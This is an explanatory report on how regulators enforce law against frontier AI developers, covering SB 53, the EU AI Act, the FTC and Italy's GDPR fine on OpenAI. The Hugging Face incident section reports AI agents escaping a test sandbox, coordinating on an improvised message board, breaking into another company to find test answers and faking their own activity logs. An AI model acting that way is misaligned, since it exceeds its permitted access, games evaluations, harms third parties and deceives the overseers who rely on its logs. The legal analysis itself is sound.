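# How regulators enforce the law against frontier AI developers: administrative, civil and criminal routes, and settlement

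## What frontier AI developers must do, and who can act when they do not

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known examples. Ordinary law on fraud, hacking and unfair business practices has always applied to these companies. Since 2025, legislators have also passed a few frontier AI statutes, which are aimed specifically at them.

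Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* counted it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026, and in the European Union a chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose models. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026).

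*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's approach, which goes by the same name. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may be wrong by the time they take effect, but waiting to regulate leaves the public exposed. The legislature therefore let the companies, which hold much of the expertise, write and publish their own safety rules, and gave public bodies the job of checking. Much of the difficulty in enforcing these laws arises because a developer can break only the commitments it has made, and the state can't check a developer's claims without seeing the evidence behind them.

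### The main duties

SB 53, which has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, sets duties for two tiers of developer. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer, which has heavier duties, is one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

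A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it finds and manages "catastrophic risk". In California, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer decides how to address each topic. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

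The other duties concern what developers disclose. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, which means making it available to third parties. A model that never leaves the company therefore doesn't require a report. For internal use, a large developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it.

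Other jurisdictions add to this list. In New York, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with a state office, renewable every two years (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). Illinois was the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Unlike California's statute, the EU's chapter directly requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose.

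### Four kinds of breach

Non-compliance means breaking one of these duties, even if no one is harmed. There are four kinds of breach, and an authority has to prove something different for each.

Failure to publish a required document is the easiest breach to prove, since anyone can check the company's website. New York's penalty clause, *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers failure to publish or transmit a "compliant" document, so a published framework that skips a required topic may also count as a breach.

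To prove that a statement was false, an authority must compare what the company told the public with what was true inside the company. California exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption makes the company's state of mind relevant in an otherwise simple civil case, and it leaves open who must prove good faith.

Whether a developer broke the law by not reporting an incident depends on whether the event met the legal definition and when the developer discovered it. The definition is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm.

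American frontier statutes reach unsafe conduct less directly than any other breach. In the findings that open SB 53, the legislature expresses the hope that developers will take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risk, but the act imposes no general duty of care. It does require developers to comply with their own frameworks, so careless testing violates SB 53 if the developer promised careful testing in its framework, but may not if the framework was vague. An authority that wants to act against carelessness itself has to use older and more general law.

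### Three routes, and settlement

In the administrative route, a regulator itself investigates, issues orders and, where the law allows, imposes fines. The company can then go to court. The European Commission enforces the AI Act this way. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but the state attorney general enforces the civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A civil penalty is money a company pays to the state for breaking the law, without a criminal conviction.

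In a civil suit, the attorney general has to persuade a court. The suit can use a frontier AI statute or general law. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. A civil suit can also end in an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

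Prosecutors bring criminal cases, and they normally have to show mens rea, the state of mind that a crime requires. ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it's downplaying safety issues* (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. Hacking law is the obvious basis for charges when a model breaks into someone else's computers.

Settlement can end a case on any of these routes, before or after the authority files anything. It can be a consent order, which binds the company as an order of an agency or court. The European equivalent is a commitments decision, which makes the company's promises binding and closes the case. Criminal prosecutors can use a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges and drop them if the company keeps to the terms, or a non-prosecution agreement, in which they file no charges if the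 company keeps to the terms.

| | Administrative route | Civil suit | Criminal route | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts the case** | The regulator | An attorney general, or an agency that sues in court | A prosecutor, in serious federal cases through a grand jury | Either side can propose it |
| **Standard of proof** | In the US, usually more likely than not; in the EU, the Commission must establish the infringement | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt | None; the parties agree on terms |
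| **State of mind** | Depends on the statute; EU fines on model providers require intent or negligence | Often none, though good faith can excuse a false statement under SB 53 | Usually intent, knowledge or recklessness | None to prove; the company may or may not admit facts |
| **Possible outcomes** | Demands for information, corrective orders, fines where the law allows | Civil penalties, injunctions, repayment, loss of profits | Conviction, fines, restitution, probation; prison for individuals | Payment, promised changes, sometimes a monitor (an outside checker) |
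| **Who reviews the decision** | Courts; the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise a fine | Appeal courts | Appeal courts | A judge, if the deal is a court order; hardly anyone, if it is a non-prosecution agreement |

In all three contested routes the authority carries the burden of proof, but the standard it must meet differs a great deal. Under the "more likely than not" standard, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence, the authority only has to show that its account is more probable than the company's. Proof beyond reasonable doubt has no agreed number but is a much higher standard. An authority can therefore win a civil penalty and lose a prosecution on the same documents. The state-of-mind requirement widens the gap, because the relevant knowledge in a large company may be spread among several people who never shared it with each other.

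### The Hugging Face incident

That last problem arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well several of its models could attack computers. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left off the safeguards that normally block such activity, to see the models' full ability, and had confined the models to an isolated test environment. Without any person telling them to, the models got out, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

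The models were working as agents, copies that each plan and carry out their own steps. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 joined the attack. The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

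For enforcement, the order in which people found out matters more than the attack itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to May, when an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal service. It made repairs and then resumed its cybersecurity tests. The leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

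Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. OpenAI says it connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and it went public on 21 July.

Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated on terms that OpenAI negotiated. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period they examined as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gave 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, or how well the company had investigated and repaired the failure. A false-statement or criminal case would need evidence of what the company knew,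 and their report is weak evidence of that, though it is good evidence of what the agents did.

California's reporting duty played no part in this. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official of the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had tentatively reached a similar view in July, finding the event "arguably" outside the definition because no one had been physically injured and the one category that doesn't require harm depends on contested ideas such as deception. The METR and OpenAI reports came out sixteen days after Snow testified. According to Mission Local's summary of the findings, agents faked parts of their own activity logs. That strengthens the argument for deception but does little to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which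 the category also requires. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed incidents in which their own AI systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' production systems. Mission Local reported both companies' cases and another OpenAI incident, uncovered by Reuters, in which agents took over a German website in May. It noted that SB 53 did not cover any of these either. OpenAI's spokesman has since told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the state's lawsuit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

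### How a breach comes to light

Regulators depend mostly on the companies for the information they need to enforce these statutes. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued before any major incident had tested the law that SB 53 contains no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in the summer of 2026 mostly supported this argument.

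The legislature designed the system to rely on developers' own incident reports. Only a narrow set of incidents triggers a report, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has had nothing to report or has failed to report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

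Voluntary disclosure filled some of the gap. Arnold and Llerena see a perverse incentive in relying on it, because companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI's experience is consistent with this, as it published a good deal about the incident and California then sued it. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI did not face the same choice between disclosure and silence as a developer with an undiscovered incident.

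Victims have good reason to disclose an attack, but they see only their own side of it. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it could describe what happened in detail but had not determined which model was behind it, or even whether the attacker was using a commercial service or a freely downloadable model, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. If OpenAI's alert of 19 July had not fired, the public might have known about the attack for a long time without knowing whom to hold responsible.

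Audits could in principle find a breach before it harms anyone. California's SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have annual third-party audits, but SB 53 omitted that requirement. That leaves audits that companies invite, like the METR and Redwood inquiry, in which the company decides which questions are in scope.

Whistleblowing is the channel best suited to reporting the May warning signs, which only people inside OpenAI could have seen. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) explains that SB 53 protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about dangers from catastrophic risk or violations of the law. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The special protection now goes to staff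 whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices strange agent behaviour while maintaining a server may not be covered.

A subpoena, a legally binding demand for records or testimony, depends least on the company's goodwill. After the incident, members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", in Mission Local's words. A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served an investigative subpoena in October. By the time the state sued in November, OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). In late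 July the company had publicly mentioned only "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed credentials on other services. The two counts measure different things, so they do not contradict each other, but the state ended up knowing more than the public did.

Detecting an incident does not prove that a developer broke the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reported. IBTimes UK more carefully described the 80 as cases OpenAI had reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. To win on any one of them, the state has to show which duty OpenAI broke and support each element of that breach with evidence.

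The company has admitted that its models carried out the Hugging Face attack, but the admission doesn't prove any of the four breaches. To show that the company failed to report an incident, the state would have to overcome its own official's testimony that the reporting threshold was not met. A false-statement case would require a particular claim about safety and evidence that the company had no reasonable basis for it at the time. Proving unsafe conduct under SB 53 would require comparing the published framework with what the testing teams did in May, June and July.

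Nearly all of that evidence is on OpenAI's computers. Some of it consists of activity logs that the agents partly falsified, so investigators will need other records to check them against. SB 53 helps a little by requiring a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted text for five years, which gives investigators time to subpoena it. They will also need witnesses, because the difference between an ordinary civil violation and something worse depends on who understood what. OpenAI says that one team saw the agents' messages in May and that the leaders of the July response did not know of the message board. That account would help it against a charge that it acted knowingly, but would hurt it in a case about careless supervision.

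## The administrative route: information requests, orders and fines

On the administrative route, a regulator can demand records like these without first filing a lawsuit. Two regulators are using this route against frontier developers in late 2026: the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The Commission can fine a developer for a first violation, but the FTC usually has to issue an order and wait for the company to break it.

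### How a case moves through the EU AI Act

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer answers to one regulator for its models rather than to 27 national ones. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which it created in 2024. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explained. The heaviest duties, in Article 55, apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU, secure them and report serious incidents.

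A case can begin with a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, or an alert from a panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The first formal step is usually a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act obliges developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The AI Office headed its first requests "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer because recipients of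 simple requests about certain AI systems are free not to answer. A provider of a general-purpose model has to answer, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't.

If a developer's answers don't contain enough information to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. The developer has to give access through its programming interface or by more intrusive means, including the source code. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparable power.

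Article 93 contains the power to make a developer change something. The Act politely calls these measures "requests", but ignoring one is grounds for a fine. The Commission may use them where "necessary and appropriate", and the rest of the test depends on the measure:

- To enforce the basic duties on documentation, copyright and EU representation, the Commission needs to show nothing more.
- To make a developer reduce a systemic risk, it needs an Article 92 evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
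- To restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, the article sets no further condition.

Oddly, the most drastic measure has the loosest wording. The courts would probably interpret it narrowly, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, and a developer would argue that a milder one would have worked. Before requesting any measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The developer may offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

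The Commission can impose a fine without going through all these steps first. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the fining clause as of July 2026, caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules on models, failing to answer an information request properly, failing to carry out an Article 93 measure, or refusing access for an evaluation. In each case, it must find that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently".

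Within the ceiling, the amount depends on the "nature, gravity and duration" of the infringement, and it must be appropriate as well as "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The article has no minimum fine and no set amounts for particular violations, so nobody can yet say how large the fine for a typical violation would be.

The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine. For other measures, Article 94 applies the safeguards of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, under which the Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The developer then has about two months to challenge the decision in the General Court, and either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The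 judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a challenge carries some risk. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless the judges suspend it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that spells out how to meet the Act's requirements. Developers have the same duties whether or not they sign it, but signatories can point to the Code as their means of compliance, while others have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

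Article 101 requires the Commission to take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. Keeping the commitments presumably lowers the fine, but a signatory that broke them would have trouble claiming that it hadn't known what the law required. The Code is also more precise than the Act in places. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

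### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It probably sent the first information requests on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives, because the date Mondaq gives, 29 August, was a Saturday. The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

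The Commission's tone then hardened. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

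On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the questions to reporters in Lisbon. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The AI Office asked how many incidents had happened and which ones had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. Its questions also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

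Both companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, it had not fined any developer under these rules or announced a formal proceeding. Virkkunen distinguished the information requests from an investigation, though some earlier headlines had described them as one.

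A formal case would involve a dispute over what the Act covers. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission says this happened with Hugging Face.

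The Act's text offers some support to each side. Article 2 withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", which could describe agents acting on the open internet. However, the Act defines that phrase as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to get out. The Commission may have a stronger case under Article 55, which obliges developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's *development* as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources hinted at this argument when they said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would still matter for a model that OpenAI had never released.

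The companies might also have a defence based on timing. The duties on model developers have applied since August 2025, but Article 101, the fining clause, took effect only on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack had ended in mid-July. EU law forbids retroactive penalties, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for something it did before then. The Commission could answer that the duty already existed and that the company knew a fining power was coming. No court has decided the question. The Commission could avoid the issue by bringing a case about failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment or a misleading answer to its questions.

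### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC has no frontier AI statute to enforce, so it relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent for either.

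An FTC case begins with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. When the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can vote to issue an administrative complaint. An administrative law judge inside the agency then holds a hearing much like a trial. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners, who can issue a cease-and-desist order. The company has 60 days to challenge that order in a federal appeals court, which must accept the FTC's findings of fact if the evidence supports them. Most companies settle before this point by accepting a consent order.

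The order tells the company what to stop doing or do differently, but carries no fine. "Unfair" and "deceptive" are broad words, and Congress chose not to punish companies for misjudging what they cover. The order gives the company precise notice, and it can face penalties if it then disobeys. The maximum penalty, as set in January 2025, is $53,088 for each violation of a final order, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 came from a case alleging that it had violated such an order.

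For decades the FTC got around this limit by using Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. Courts read the section as also allowing them to order companies to give up their profits or repay customers. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* in April 2021. A lower court had ordered Scott Tucker, who ran a payday lending business, to pay about $1.27 billion for deceiving borrowers. The justices held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorize courts to order such payments. The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19, but if the company broke no specific FTC rule, the agency must first win an administrative order and then show that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

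However, a company can face penalties at once if it knowingly violates a specific FTC rule, or if it knew the FTC had already condemned the same practice in a litigated case against someone else. Neither exception obviously fits a developer whose agents escape from a test. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties. That is true in general, but penalties are an unlikely first outcome here.

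An order can be a heavy burden on a company even without a fine. FTC orders typically last 20 years, and they can require a company to delete AI models. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models that it had built with users' photos without proper consent. A frontier developer would probably mind a modest fine less than an order to change how it tests its models, backed by a penalty for each day it failed to comply.

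### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The material requested included documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and content about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

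The inquiry also covers METR, which both companies used to analyse their incidents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). When the inquiry became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). By early November it had announced no formal action against either company and given no date for the testimony.

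The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, in which it would compare the companies' safety claims to customers with their own records. An unfairness case looks harder on the known facts, because the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers. The Hugging Face attack exposed some internal datasets and credentials at one company, and the FTC would have to link that exposure to harm to ordinary users.

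Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Reuters in September that companies must answer for harm their chatbots do, and that reviews of the logs had shown systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, Infobae reported. His view could matter in either kind of case. OpenAI says no one told its models to attack Hugging Face, but if Ferguson is right, the company would find it harder to treat an attack as an unforeseeable accident, because someone there wrote the instructions.

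### The Italian fine on OpenAI

Neither inquiry has led to a penalty, so the best record of what happens to a penalty comes from European privacy law. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case on its own initiative after reading about the bug in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and on 11 April it suspended the ban in return for a list of changes.

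Within weeks, the ban had led OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, an age check, and a way for people to opt out of having their data used for training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The fine took much longer. The Garante notified OpenAI of its formal allegations in January 2024 and reached its decision on 2 November. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using people's data, had told users too little, had no system for checking ages and had failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach. OpenAI had also not run an information campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023. The Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

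OpenAI challenged the decision in the civil court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company established in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it is established. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante, Italy's regulator, made its formal allegations, the Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment.

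The Garante argued that it kept the violations already complete by then and sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court rejected the distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first one has already adopted a final decision. The court also reasoned that a regulator shouldn't have to settle the nature of a violation before anyone knows whether it has the power to decide the case.

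*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and argues that it opens an enforcement gap around a product's launch. Under the ruling, a company can enter the European market without an office there and open one after a regulator starts a case, and the case then moves to another country's regulator. The new regulator can in theory pick up the case, but by March 2026 no European authority had a surviving final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, although several had opened investigations in 2023. The court's rule is clear, however, and it reduces the risk that two regulators claim the same case or that none does.

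Three years after the bug, OpenAI owed nothing and the court had released its guarantee, but the judgment does not clear the company of the violations. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that counts the result among its client successes, presents it as a complete victory in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). The Cross-Border Data Forum, writing before the court had published its reasons, thought the findings "difficult to contest on the merits". The Garante said at the time that it would need to read the reasons before deciding whether to appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists no appeal in its timeline of the case.

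A developer could not defeat an AI Act fine in quite this way, because the Commission has exclusive power over general-purpose models wherever the company puts its European office. But either the dispute over testing or the one over the August start date could similarly end a case before any judge considers whether the developer was careless.

### Speed, expertise and political pressure

The Garante's ban came ten days after the bug, while its fine took more than nineteen months. An order can therefore arrive while the product is still in use, but a fine probably won't, especially in an industry that replaces its leading models every few months. Informal pressure can also work quickly. In 2024 Ireland's data protection authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. The same authority took X to court that August, and by September X had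 agreed to stop using such posts to train its chatbot Grok. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits these interventions with real changes, but points out that they set no precedent that other companies could use to learn what the law requires.

The Commission sent its first requests only 22 days after its powers began, but four months in, it was still reading the answers on the summer's incidents. The legal tests partly explain the slow progress. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and a sound evaluation of a frontier model takes skilled people and a secure place to work. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can draw on the expert panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

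That is probably not enough. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, only some of whom would work on AI safety. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups call on the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The FTC has even broader duties, covering fraud, privacy, advertising and mergers across most of the American economy with a little over a thousand staff. Given that workload, its decision to include METR in the inquiry makes sense, because few people outside the companies have studied the agents' logs so closely.

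The two regulators face different political pressures. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Ferguson, who runs the FTC's inquiry, also co-chairs the president's working group on AI. In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX", and he hosted AI executives for the signing of a voluntary safety pledge the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry. But the working group has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. A regulator this close to the president can drop cases he dislikes or pursue companies he dislikes. Anthropic told investors in its share filing that it will probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny.

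President Trump can't dismiss European commissioners, but he can retaliate against the EU. He has accused it of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions further. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so if it fined OpenAI, it would have to deal with any tariffs that followed. So far it has been willing to take that risk in other areas. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the conduct of very large online platforms.

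### Whether fines survive in court

The Commission's record in court is better than the Italian case might suggest. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice upheld a €4.1 billion fine on Google for abusing the market position of its Android phone software, according to *Diritto e nuove tecnologie* (2026). The Commission had imposed the fine in 2018, and the litigation lasted almost eight years, during which the General Court reduced the amount slightly.

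Courts have been less forgiving when a regulator skipped part of its analysis. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the General Court struck down part of a Commission decision that had brought Meta's Marketplace service under the Digital Markets Act, because the Commission had not properly assessed changes Meta had already made to the service. AI developers change their safeguards constantly and will do so after an incident, so the Commission will need to keep its evidence current and explain why the changes aren't enough.

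In March 2026, within days of the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled Amazon's €746 million privacy fine. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault or proportionality before setting the fine. A court could annul a fine on an AI developer for a similar omission, because Article 101 requires the Commission to show intent or negligence and to set a proportionate amount.

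On negligence, the Commission's best evidence may be OpenAI's own account of the warning signs its staff saw in May.

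## Civil penalties under laws written for frontier AI

The European Commission can fine a developer by its own decision, but under the American frontier AI statutes an attorney general has to sue and persuade a court to award the penalty. The clauses that allow this are only a few lines long and leave open some of the questions that would determine how much a developer pays.

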